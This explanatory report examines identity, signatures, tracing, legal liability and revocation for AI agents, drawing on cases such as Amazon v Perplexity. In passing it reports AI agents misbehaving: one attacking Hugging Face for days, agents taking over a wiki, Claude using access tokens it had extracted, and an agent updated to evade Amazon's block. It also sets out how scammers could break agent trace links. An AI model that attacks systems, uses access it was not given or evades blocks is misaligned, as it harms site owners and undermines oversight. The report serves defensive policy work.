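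The victim sometimes notices an attack before the agent's operator does. An OpenAI agent spent days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI noticed only after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it. Hugging Face could have learned from a signature whom to call during the attack, and the call might have led OpenAI to stop its agent sooner. This would have worked only if the agent's traffic came directly from OpenAI, because an agent that attacks through a third party's hijacked machine leaves that machine's address in the log.

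In another case, the main failure was in notifying the people affected. OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it, according to Nolan (2026). Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. If OpenAI had signed the agents' requests, the wiki's owners could have found the company's name in their own logs without waiting for OpenAI to tell them. But a company that would rather keep quiet has little reason to sign, so this benefit depends on signatures being automatic or compulsory.

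### One key for many agents

When several agents share one API key, as they did at nearly half the organisations in the Gravitee survey, a log can be complete and still not show which agent was responsible. Suppose the travel company's booking assistant, its price checker and an employee's test script all use the same key, K7, to reach the hotel's booking interface. All forty bookings then appear in the hotel's log under K7. The hotel issued the key, so it knows which company to call, but neither the hotel nor the travel company can tell from the log which program sent the requests.

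The travel company could compare the times with its own records, which works if only one program was busy. If a thousand copies of the assistant were running, several may have contacted the hotel in the same second, and the two companies' clocks may differ by more than a second. The company also can't rule out a thief or a former employee who kept a copy of the key. Because the hotel has the key too, the company could suggest that the hotel made the entries.

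Sub-agents make the problem worse. If the assistant lends K7 to a sub-agent, the hotel sees the same key, and the log contains no sign that a second agent was involved.

An agent can also use an access token that its operator never gave it. One group of cases in Anthropic's October report involved Claude bypassing a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. Novaknown, drawing on a breakdown by PPC Land, adds that these cases included Claude querying a state database with access tokens it had extracted. The database's log would presumably show a valid token, and anyone who assumed the token's owner had made the queries would question that owner first.

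The travel company could avoid most of this by giving each instance its own key. Or it could sign every request with the company's key, include the instance's number in the signed part, and keep a private table matching each number to a program, a user and a start time. A gateway should add the number, because an agent under an attacker's control could otherwise use another instance's number.

### From a scam call back to its author

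Instance numbers within one company are not enough if an agent hires help from others. In the telephone-scam case from Chan, Kolt and colleagues, the scammer's agent creates sub-agents, possibly at several operators. Each sub-agent's ID contains a parent link, which is the ID of the instance that created it. The first agent's ID contains child links to the instances it created. The police could work backwards as follows:

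1. A victim reports the time of the call. The telephone company finds its record of the call, which includes the sub-agent's ID.
2. The ID leads to the sub-agent's operator. With a warrant, the police can read that operator's logs and see what the sub-agent said and who gave it the script.
3. The parent link leads to the first agent and its operator, whose logs contain the user's original instruction.
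4. The first operator's account records lead to a person, through payment details or an identity check.

Once the police have found the first agent, they can use its child links to find the remaining sub-agents. That could lead them to victims who never complained, and to operators who don't know they are hosting a scam. With parent links alone, the police would find only the sub-agents that someone had reported.

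The trace depends on the records kept at each step. If each of the four steps had a 90% chance of success, independently of the others, the police would complete the trace about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Traces with more steps would succeed less often, so operators would need to agree on a minimum period for keeping their logs.

Parent links can also be false. A scammer could start a sub-agent and name a stranger's agent as its parent. The sub-agent's operator should therefore accept a parent link only if the parent's operator has signed it.

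Even with signed links, a determined user can break parts of the trail.

| Link | How the user could break it |
|---|---|
| From the call to the sub-agent's ID | Choose an operator that issues no IDs, if the telephone company still connects the call |
| From the sub-agent to its parent | Start the sub-agent by hand and paste in the script |
| From the first agent to an operator | Run the first agent at home |
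| From the account to a person | Register with a stolen identity, or use someone else's account |
| From the instruction to the logs | Delete the conversation, if the operator then erases its own copy |

Pasting is the easiest of these and probably the hardest to detect. The second operator sees an ordinary customer opening a session and typing text. It could discover the connection only by comparing that text with what people had typed at other companies, which would seriously intrude on everyone else's privacy.

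But a scammer who pastes the script becomes the direct user of every sub-agent. The trail from the telephone call is then shorter, because the sub-agent's operator has the scammer's own account on file. Breaking the parent link helps the scammer only if that account was opened under a false identity. So checking who opens an account matters more than the links between agents, at least against someone trying to hide. The links are more useful when an honest user's agent creates sub-agents that go wrong, since nobody has tried to remove them.

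A person who runs everything at home also avoids the account check. In the matplotlib case there was no separate operator with customer records, only GitHub and the companies that supplied the models. If the person running the agent had used an open model on the same computer, the model companies would have had nothing to disclose either.

The IETF took up tracing at its 127th meeting, in San Francisco in November 2026, in a session called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT). It was a "Birds of a Feather" session, where participants discuss a problem and whether it needs a working group. Flanagan's account of the week contains questions, such as what a service needs to know about a sub-agent that contacts it, but no agreed design. Flanagan argues that not everyone in a transaction needs every answer, and warns that traceability can expose a user's plans.

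In the scam case, the sub-agent's operator could limit that risk by encrypting the parent link before adding it to the ID and keeping the decryption key. The telephone company has to store the sub-agent's ID, but it doesn't need to know which agent was the parent. It could still hand over a useful call record without being able to read the chain, and the police would need to serve a warrant on the operator to follow the chain further. Encrypting the link differently for each call would also help, because otherwise the telephone company could tell that two sub-agents had the same parent.

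## Who is liable for what an agent does, and what can a credential prove in court?

A credential is evidence of who did what, but the person it names may not be legally liable. If a courier damages a parked car during a delivery, the courier's employer usually pays, even though the driving licence names only the courier. Similarly, a token might show that a customer approved a booking without making that customer liable for a fault in the travel company's software.

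In their legal dispute, Amazon and the AI start-up Perplexity largely agreed on how an agent worked, but two US courts disagreed about who had used it to enter Amazon's computers.

### An undeclared shopping assistant

Perplexity released a web browser called Comet in 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, as Chrome does, and has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. The Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), the appeal ruling in the case, describes how the Assistant shops:

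1. The user asks the Assistant to find an item on Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The browser on the user's computer sends the resulting requests to Amazon.

Amazon requires agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of its website, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). It told Perplexity's chief executive both before and after Comet's release that the company's agents were not welcome. Declaring the Assistant in the User-Agent text would have let Amazon block it, and Perplexity chose not to do so. Amazon still put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025. Amazon's complaint alleges that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to get round the barrier, according to PPC Land's *Amazon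 sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the User-Agent text after the block.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. It accused the company of disguising an agent as a human shopper and demanded transparency, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (2025). Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and its Californian equivalent. Under the federal Act, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused losses of at least $5,000 in a year.

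On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a pre-trial order restraining Perplexity. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Amazon could show the required loss because its employees had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that the order barred Perplexity from using agents in Amazon's systems and told it to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained. The appeal court suspended the order while it considered the case.

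### Why the court said the user enters

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western United States, threw out the injunction on 4 August 2026. The Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges read "whoever" as a person or an organisation, and treated the Assistant as a tool. To access a computer means to enter it, and only the user's browser had communicated with Amazon's servers. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but the judges did not consider this entering Amazon's computers. They therefore concluded that the user had accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

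Earlier cases gave the judges limited guidance. In one, Power Ventures kept causing messages to be sent through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, and the court held it liable even though its users had agreed. But that court mainly discussed permission and assumed that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook. In another case, a lower court cleared a browser extension that passively recorded data Facebook had already sent to its users. The Assistant does more, since it moves around the site.

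The judges also noted that the Act is mainly a criminal law, so courts resolve any ambiguity in it against liability. Under Amazon's reading, a shopper who used the Assistant might have been guilty of helping Perplexity break in.

This is a sensible reading of a hacking law, but it would be a poor general test of responsibility. Suppose two companies' agents make the same forty bookings after the same instruction. The first works in the customer's browser and the second in a browser on the company's server. Under the court's reasoning, the customer accesses the hotel's website in the first case, but the company might in the second, even though the company's servers may have determined every click in both.

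The judges seem to have been aware of this danger, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Their ruling covers what access means under the two hacking laws, on the evidence then before them. They left open whether Perplexity might control the Assistant closely enough to count as entering Amazon's servers, and whether it could be liable in other ways, such as in tort, the law of civil wrongs. They added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* points out that the judges assessed only who was likely to win and did not decide the case.

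The law firm Ropes & Gray lists breach of contract, unfair competition and trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property) as claims that a website could still bring. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds interference with contracts and the US ban on circumventing technical protections for copyrighted work. These claims can matter a great deal even after a website loses an appeal under the hacking law. LinkedIn lost such an appeal to the data company hiQ, but the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with hiQ owing $500,000 and subject to a permanent injunction.

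Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeal court something that its own servers contradicted. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, notes that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law.

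### What a credential would have changed

If Perplexity had signed the Assistant's requests, Amazon could have reliably recognised the agent and would presumably have blocked it. The lawsuit might then never have started, but Comet's customers could not have used the Assistant on Amazon. An operator that expects to be blocked therefore has a reason not to sign.

The signature probably would not have changed the ruling on access. Nobody doubted that Perplexity had made the Assistant or that it was working in customers' accounts. The judges wanted to know whose computer had communicated with Amazon's, and a signature with Perplexity's name does not settle that.

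Signing could even have weakened Perplexity's defence. Because Comet runs on customers' computers, a private key shared by every copy of the browser would soon leak. Perplexity's servers could instead sign each request before the browser sent it, but Amazon could then argue that Perplexity approved every request and so controlled the agent. Wilson Sonsini advises operators to avoid connecting their own systems directly to the websites their agents visit, and a cautious lawyer might extend that advice to signing. Perplexity could avoid both problems by certifying a separate key for each copy of Comet, although websites could then use the key to track the person using that copy.

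Amazon blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, on 20 September, the day before Amazon filed the new complaint. It objected, among other things, that Muse does not identify itself while browsing. Some of Meta's traffic began to carry signatures about three weeks later, but a signature would address only that objection. Amazon also objects that Muse appears to store customers' login details, though Meta denies that the agent can see them, and Amazon wants the right to refuse agents altogether.

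A credential naming the user would have added little to the case against Perplexity, because Amazon already knew which customer was logged in and Chesney had accepted that customers gave the Assistant permission. The dispute was about Amazon's permission, which a customer can't grant.

A token proving that a customer sent the agent could, however, have helped Amazon against that customer. Constantin reports that the message shown to Muse's users says an unauthorised agent breaches the conditions "to which our customers have agreed". If the customer is the person who accesses the site, the token is also evidence that the customer broke those conditions. Amazon is unlikely to sue shoppers over this, but it could close their accounts.

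### When the customer has to pay

The hotel's dispute over forty rooms is about a contract, so a court would ask different questions. The hotel could claim that the customer agreed to buy the rooms. An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense, meaning a person or company with duties to someone else, but contracts made through software can still bind people.

Forty-nine US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. It allows software to form a contract even if nobody reviewed the terms. It treats an electronic record as a person's if it was that person's act, which can be proved in any way, including by showing how well a security procedure works. A signed token would be relevant evidence, but the customer could counter it with evidence of a stolen phone or a faulty program.

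In 2024, UNCITRAL, the UN commission on international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for legislatures that binds nobody until a country enacts it. Under the model law, a contract is not invalid merely because software made it. The parties can agree on how to decide whose action the system's action was. If they don't, it belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose. That wording leaves some doubt about whose action the forty bookings were, since the customer used the assistant to book a room and the travel company used it to serve the customer.

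Under the Model Law, the hotel could not rely on the order if the customer could not reasonably have expected it and the hotel knew, or should have known, that the customer did not expect it. A token that allowed one room would be strong evidence for the customer on both points. Without the token, the hotel could argue that people do book forty rooms for weddings and conferences.

It may be hard to show what a company knew when its software accepted the order automatically. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading software completed sales at about 250 times the market price after a fault on a currency exchange, and the exchange reversed them. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what the programmer knew when writing the software, found no knowledge of the mistake, and held the exchange liable for reversing the trades. By the same reasoning, a hotel whose system accepts any order might argue that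 nobody there knew of an error. That argument would be less convincing if the system had received a one-room limit and someone had programmed it to ignore such limits.

Ordinary agency law may also apply, because the travel company can be the customer's legal agent. If so, it can bind the customer to deals within the authority the customer gave it or led the hotel to believe it had. The customer owes nothing on a deal that exceeds that authority unless they accept it afterwards, for instance by using the rooms.

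A company that claims authority it does not have can owe compensation to the other side. The hotel would therefore have a claim against the travel company if the assistant had said it was booking for the customer. But the claim normally fails if the hotel knew the authority was missing. A detailed token can therefore hurt a hotel that ignores it, because the customer is not bound beyond one room and the travel company can point out that the limit was in the token the hotel received.

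### When the operator was careless

To win a negligence claim against the travel company, the hotel must prove that the company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a loss that the law compensates. Setting no upper limit on retries might well be careless. The loss is a bigger obstacle, because English and US courts generally do not compensate strangers for purely financial losses caused by negligence. If empty rooms were the hotel's only loss, it would probably do better with a contract claim or the claim about missing authority.

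The customer is in a stronger position because they dealt directly with the travel company. In the United Kingdom, for example, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires a business to perform a service with reasonable care and skill. Consumer law also forbids misleading claims, so a company risks breaking the law if it advertises an assistant that "always asks before it buys" when the assistant can buy without asking.

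In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline to pay for careless misinformation from its website chatbot. The chatbot had given Jake Moffatt the wrong answer about claiming a bereavement discount after travel. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this. Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation, and he needed no credential to link the chatbot to Air Canada because it was on the airline's own site.

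California has since barred a version of Air Canada's argument. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not make them liable, though. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else shares the blame.

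A travel company that can no longer blame the AI may try to use credentials to show that the developer released a faulty version, or that the customer approved forty rooms. AB 316 may therefore encourage companies to keep better records of what the other parties did.

The EU has no special negligence rules for AI. The European Commission withdrew its proposal for an AI Liability Directive in 2025, so claims that an operator was careless depend mainly on each country's law.

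### When the developer's product was defective

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets a claimant hold a developer liable without proving carelessness. The claimant must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. The 1985 directive continues to cover earlier products.

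The directive would not help the hotel. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or destroyed data. Property and data used solely for professional purposes are excluded. A customer who only lost money on forty rooms could not claim either. A patient might be able to claim if a medical agent that could not watch video missed a specialist's assessment and the patient received the wrong treatment.

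That patient could sue several parties. The company that put the agent on the market may be liable as its manufacturer, and the company that trained the model may be liable as the maker of a defective component. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control also becomes a manufacturer, so an operator that fine-tunes a model could take on the same kind of liability as the developer. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes a model for free will usually not be liable under it.

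An attestation of the model version would be most useful in this kind of case, because it could show whether the developer had already fixed the fault in a later version, whether the operator had added an adapter, and perhaps which directive applies. A model released in November 2026 falls under the old directive, but a version substantially modified in January 2027 can fall under the new one.

The patient would rarely hold this evidence, so the directive lets a court order the defendant to disclose it once the claimant has made a plausible case. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A developer could use signed records of each version to rebut such a presumption, so it has a reason to keep them even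 if no website requests them.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

| Claim | What the claimant has to prove | Most useful attestation | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel against customer, for the price of forty rooms | The customer allowed the order, or led the hotel to think so | User's permission | Whether the customer understood what they were approving |
| Hotel against travel company, for lacking authority | The company said it was acting for the customer and went beyond its permission | Operator, together with user's permission | What the assistant told the hotel, and whether the hotel knew the limit |
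| Customer against travel company, for poor service | The company ran the assistant without reasonable care | Operator; behaviour as supporting evidence | Logs, earlier complaints and the reasons for the retry rule |
| Injured person against developer, for a defect | The model was defective and the defect caused the injury | Model version | Tests of the model, and the effect of the operator's instructions |
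| Website against operator, for breach of its terms | The operator accepted the terms and its agent broke them | Operator | Whether the operator or only the customer accepted them |

A certificate of tested behaviour can help either side. The travel company could use it to show that it took care. The customer could use it to show that the company knew the assistant had passed tests only for single rooms, but let it handle group bookings anyway.

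This evidence is useful only if a court accepts that it is genuine. The US Federal Rules of Evidence make this fairly easy. A qualified person can certify in writing that a system produces accurate records, or that the hash of a copy matches the original, often without having to testify. In the EU, courts presume that data under a qualified electronic seal is unaltered and came from the stated organisation, but the seal must be based on a certificate from a supervised provider. A Web Bot Auth signature made with a key the travel company simply published on its own website would not get this presumption, although a court could still consider it.

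The hotel also has to keep the signed parts of each request, the signature and the list of keys, so that the signature can be checked again in court. Suppose the forty bookings arrive in January 2027 and the trial takes place in 2029. By then, the travel company will probably have replaced its keys, so the hotel won't be able to fetch the old public key and repeat the check. A log entry that reads "signature valid" would prove only that the hotel's software accepted the signature at the time.

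Even this may not be enough, because the hotel could have created a key pair itself and saved the public key in a file labelled with the travel company's address. A neutral party could prevent this dispute by recording a digest of each company's published key list every day. Transparency logs already do something similar for website certificates.

### Who should have kept the records

A negligence claim depends on what a reasonable company would have done, and courts often look at industry practice to decide this. The 2026 Singapore Consensus could become evidence of that practice. It divides the duties of identifying an agent among model developers, agent developers, deployers and cloud platforms.

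Those duties could help a court divide the blame. If the developer changed the model without telling anyone, the travel company could argue that it had no reason to test the assistant again, but that argument fails if the developer announced the change. If a thief copied a credential from a cloud platform and used it elsewhere, the court could ask whether the platform had offered a way to tie credentials to its machines and whether the travel company had turned it on.

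The companion report on agents, whose steering committee includes Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), lists traceable identity and auditability as separate principles among ten. The distinction is useful to a court because the travel company might identify every instance correctly but keep no record of what any of them did. The report also extends responsibility to open-source projects, where there may be no company to hold a duty. The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer ran on open-source software.

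The Consensus has no legal force, and its organisers describe it as a scientific document, not a policy. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the practices behind the ten principles vary in maturity, and that those for multi-agent systems are among the least settled. A court could reasonably expect a travel company to give its agents separate keys in 2026, but it would be harder to justify expecting the company to trace every sub-agent hired by another company's agent. However, the executive summary states that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and a claimant's lawyer would probably cite that statement.

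### A valid signature and an innocent signer

Even if the hotel has a valid signature from the travel company, the signature alone does not show that the company was at fault. A thief may have copied the key, or a web page may have hijacked the assistant. A court may still be tempted to treat the signature as settling the case.

The British Post Office scandal shows the danger of trusting such records too much. Between 1999 and 2015, UK courts convicted more than 900 people who ran post office branches, largely on evidence from an accounting system called Horizon that showed money missing. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon's bugs could create false shortfalls and that staff at the supplier, Fujitsu, could insert transactions that appeared to come from the branch. The branch managers couldn't prove any of this at their trials because the Post Office and Fujitsu had the technical records.

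European payment law has a better rule. If a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank's record that someone used the customer's card or login is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised it, committed fraud or was grossly negligent. The bank needs more evidence. Courts could treat agents' signatures the same way, as a good reason to ask the signer for an explanation.

How much explanation a court demands should depend on who holds the records. The travel company can search its logs, show when it discovered a theft and produce the web page that hijacked its assistant. A court can fairly expect the company to do so, and draw conclusions if it won't. A person who runs an agent at home may have no logs and may not understand what a private key is. Presuming that this person sent everything signed with their key would repeat the mistake of the Horizon cases.

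A company with an innocent explanation for the signature may still be at fault in another way. It might have left its stolen key in a public folder or, if its assistant was hijacked, ignored well-known advice to limit what an agent can do after reading an untrusted page. The hotel would then have to prove that the company was careless in guarding the key or the assistant, and the signature would not help prove that.

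### Permission as a shield for the operator

Delegation tokens create the opposite danger, that an operator will use the customer's permission to avoid its own responsibility. An operator might argue as Perplexity did in the Amazon case. Perplexity told the court that the Assistant had no intent apart from what the user directed, so any intent should be attributed to the user. The judges attributed the act of access to the user, but they did not say that the user was responsible for everything the Assistant did.

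A travel company could make the same argument using a token as evidence. Suppose its sign-up page asks customers to "allow hotel bookings" and its software turns this permission into a token with no limit on rooms or price. The assistant then books forty rooms because of the company's retry rule. The company could produce the token and correctly say that the customer authorised hotel bookings and that these were hotel bookings.

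This argument fails because what the customer owes the hotel is separate from what the travel company owes the customer. Based on the token, a court may decide that the customer must pay the hotel, which had no reason to doubt the order. But the token does not show that the travel company served the customer with reasonable care, and giving broad permission does not mean agreeing to accept careless work. If the company's retry rule caused the extra bookings, the customer could pay the hotel and recover the money from the company.

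The company might add a term making the customer responsible for everything the assistant does. Under EU law, a standard term is unfair, and does not bind a consumer, if it creates a significant imbalance between the parties contrary to good faith. A court could well find the company's term unfair, especially if the customer had no practical way to supervise the assistant. A business customer would have much less protection.

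The token itself could include a digest of the customer's original instruction and of the approval screen, so that the travel company could not later substitute different wording. It could also record whether the customer chose each limit or left it at the company's default. The customer should receive a copy at the time. If the company cannot produce the sentence the customer typed, a court should read any gap in the permission against the company, because it designed the form and had the best chance to keep the record.

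## What can be revoked when an agent goes wrong, and how fast?

A court may take years to decide who pays for the forty rooms, so the hotel would rather stop the remaining thirty-five bookings after the fifth. It can refuse them if somebody notices in time, but the assistant may be sending the same orders to other hotels, which don't yet know anything is wrong. Revoking the assistant's credential is the standard way to warn them.

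Which credential to revoke, and who may do so, depends on what went wrong.

| Event | What to revoke | Who has the authority | What should keep working |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the operator's signing key | The key, and any certificate that contains it | The operator, and the certification authority if there is a certificate | The operator's name and address, with a new key |
| The user withdraws permission | The delegation token and every token derived from it | The user, usually through the authorisation server | The operator's service to other users |
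| A model version proves defective | The developer's attestation of that version | The developer | Agents that have moved to another version |
| The operator misbehaves | Its registry entry, or the certificate linking its key to a company | The registry's keeper or the certification authority | Other operators that use the same model |
| A behavioural certificate lapses | Nothing if it has expired; the certificate itself if a change to the agent has voided it early | The issuer | Work that does not require the certificate |

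An operator whose key is stolen will usually want to revoke it at once, but a misbehaving operator won't, so someone else needs the power to revoke its key. Until someone does, each website can only block the operator from its own site.

A user who withdraws an agent's permission should be able to stop its sub-agents too. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a legal "kill switch" that would do this. At common law, a principal ends an agency by withdrawing the agent's authority. Under the proposal, this would also invalidate every credential derived from that authority, including those of sub-agents. Standard token exchange leaves tokens unlinked, so id.example would have to keep its own record of the tokens it had issued from the Lisbon trip token, then cancel them all.

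A developer can easily withdraw a defective model that it runs on its own servers, but switching it off halts every agent built on it. If people have downloaded the weights, the developer can only withdraw its signed statement about them. The copies still run, and a hotel that never checks model versions won't notice the withdrawal.

A lapsed behavioural certificate is the mildest of these events. The assistant may be just as reliable as it was the day before, so the hotel could ask the customer to confirm each booking instead of turning the assistant away.

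### Why the agent keeps running

Revocation makes other people's computers stop accepting an agent's requests, but it doesn't affect the computer the agent runs on. In Chan, Kolt and colleagues' example of an agent that spams a forum, the forum can cancel the agent's API token and block its IP address, but the agent keeps running and can still act everywhere else.

The forum could tell the user, who might have many agents running in the background and pay little attention to any of them. A shared ID helps the operator connect complaints from different services, but only someone who controls the agent's software or the machine it runs on can stop the agent.

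Even shutting the agent down may come too late. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe work that outlives the program that started it. Suppose the assistant has placed forty orders in a queue at an outside booking service. The travel company successfully cancels the task, revokes the assistant's token and ends its process. But the booking service has already accepted the orders and can complete them without the token.

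Zhu and Wang propose a "fence" at each service that could still carry out the work. The fence rejects anything that depends on the withdrawn authority, and the service accounts for whatever it accepted before the fence went up. If a service does not answer, the result is "indeterminate", and nobody may treat the shutdown as complete. In small tests without real outside services, a scheduled action still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only withdrew the authority. It did not go through in two runs that also used fences. The method covers only services that have agreed to take part, so it would suit a company's regular suppliers better than the open web.

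An agent whose token has been revoked may be able to request another. South therefore advises organisations to revoke a compromised agent's current credentials and delete its identity from every connected system.

The operator can stop an agent on its own machines much faster than the agent's credential can be revoked. *Law at the Speed of AI* gives the example of NVIDIA's Sentry, which monitors agents from outside the machine they run on. NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary. This makes quarantine a better emergency stop than revocation if the operator is willing to use it, but it doesn't protect against misconduct by the operator itself.

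### Four ways to spread the news

Suppose the issuer has revoked the assistant's certificate. The hotel could find out in one of four ways.

1. **Revocation list.** The issuer adds the certificate's serial number to a signed list and publishes it. The hotel's server downloads the whole list from time to time and looks up each certificate in its copy.
2. **Live status check.** When the assistant arrives, the hotel's server asks the issuer's server about that one certificate and waits for a signed answer. Websites' certificates have long used the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) for this.
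3. **Short-lived credential.** The issuer gives the assistant a credential that lasts for minutes or days, and the assistant keeps renewing it. To revoke it, the issuer refuses the next renewal.
4. **Pushed signal.** The hotel subscribes to notices from the issuer. The issuer sends a signed notice when it revokes a credential, and the hotel's servers stop accepting that credential.

| Method | Delay before the hotel finds out | If the issuer's server fails | What the issuer learns |
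|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | Until the next download | The hotel uses its old copy | Which services download the list, but not which agents visit them |
| Live status check | None for new requests, but every check slows the transaction | The hotel must refuse the agent or accept it unchecked | Each visit, as it happens |
| Short-lived credential | At most the time left before expiry | Agents lose access as their credentials expire | When the agent is active, and which service it visits if each credential names one |
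| Pushed signal | Seconds, if every step works | The hotel hears nothing and may not realise it | Which services have subscribed |

Websites are giving up the live check, even though it looks fastest. Let's Encrypt, the free certificate issuer, turned off its live-check service, OCSP, on 6 August 2025, mainly to protect privacy. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) explains that each check told the issuer which website somebody was visiting. Let's Encrypt chose not to keep this information, but its *Ending OCSP* warns that a government could force an issuer to collect it. The service also used considerable resources.

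Live checks had an availability problem as well. Most OCSP software "fails open": it accepts the certificate when no answer comes. An attacker who can block the answer can therefore keep using a revoked certificate. The alternative, refusing every certificate whose status is unknown, makes a site depend on a status server its owner doesn't control. Helme recalls in *Let's Encrypt to End OCSP Support in 2025* that website owners didn't like this dependence.

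The industry's rules have moved in the same direction. According to Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP*, the CA/Browser Forum voted in August 2023 to require revocation lists, make live checks optional, and allow short-lived certificates. Let's Encrypt's six-day certificates contain no address for checking revocation. Heise's *Let's Encrypt* explains that this is because revocation has been so unreliable that people could often use a compromised certificate until it expired anyway.

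Six days is a long time for an agent that can book forty rooms in a minute. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers tokens that last about five minutes, but favors live checks in most cases because quick revocation is worth a short delay. That seems right for the Lisbon trip. A live check of the booking token would reveal little more to id.example, which already knew which hotel the token was for. Checking the assistant's certificate live during every search would reveal much more to its issuer, and a list would work well enough for that certificate.

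### When a notice arrives but nothing stops

Pushing revocation notices avoids the wait for a download, but a delivered notice may have no effect. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) tested this with 16 cloud machines, including eight gateways that check an agent's calls before passing them to a tool. An identity server sent signed revocation notices to two receivers, and each receiver forwarded them to four gateways.

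When everything worked, the gateways refused all 225 test calls. The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation notice, so the revocation looked complete to the sender. But its four gateways never received the notice and allowed all 112 calls assigned to them, each of which created a file or a database record. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and on a second set of machines.

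The researchers set the number 112 in advance when they chose which gateways to cut off, so it doesn't measure how often such failures happen. But the test does show that an acknowledgement is poor evidence that a revocation has worked. In another test, an AI agent chose its own calls in ten tasks. With the same kind of fault, it made 344 calls after the revocation, 145 of which changed files or databases. When the revocation was delivered normally, the gateways refused all 31 later calls.

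Liu and colleagues would treat a revocation as complete only after every known gateway confirms that it is refusing the credential and a separate check finds no further effects during a set period. A travel company could apply this rule by asking its regular hotels to confirm that they are refusing its assistant's credential, then checking their records for new bookings. It could not do this for hotels it didn't know its assistant had visited.

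### Withdrawing a stolen web-signing key

Web Bot Auth defines no revocation mechanism. Meunier and Major explain that an operator can only delete a stolen key from its published list and wait for websites' stored copies to expire.

Their sample list tells websites to keep a copy for 86,400 seconds, which is 24 hours. Suppose the travel company discovers at noon that a thief has copied its key, and deletes the key immediately. A hotel that downloaded the list at 11:59 that morning will accept the key for almost another day, while one whose copy is nearly 24 hours old will drop it within minutes. If the hotels' download times are spread evenly, the share that still accept the key *t* hours after its deletion is

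1 − *t*/24

| Time since the key's deletion | Hotels still accepting it, with a 24-hour cache | Hotels still accepting it, with a one-hour cache |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99% | 75% |
| 1 hour | 96% | None |
| 6 hours | 75% | None |
| 12 hours | 50% | None |
| 24 hours | None | None |

Three quarters of the hotels would therefore still accept the stolen key at 6 p.m., and the average delay would be 12 hours. A one-hour cache would cut the average delay to 30 minutes, but the hotels would download the list 24 times as often. The company has to choose the shorter period before the theft, because copies the hotels have already stored keep the old period.

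The pattern would be less smooth in practice. A hotel with no stored copy would fetch the new list and reject the thief immediately. Hotels behind the same proxy company might all drop the key at once. The draft allows a website to fetch the list again when a request uses a key it doesn't recognise. The travel company could therefore send each hotel a request signed with its new key, and some hotels would probably update early.

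Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only measure that works faster than deleting the key. Short lifetimes limit the replay of a copied signature, but a thief who has the private key can make a new signature, with a new expiry time, for every request. The key's own expiry date limits that thief better. In the sample list, it falls 30 days after the key's start date, which gives some protection against an unnoticed theft if websites enforce the expiry date.

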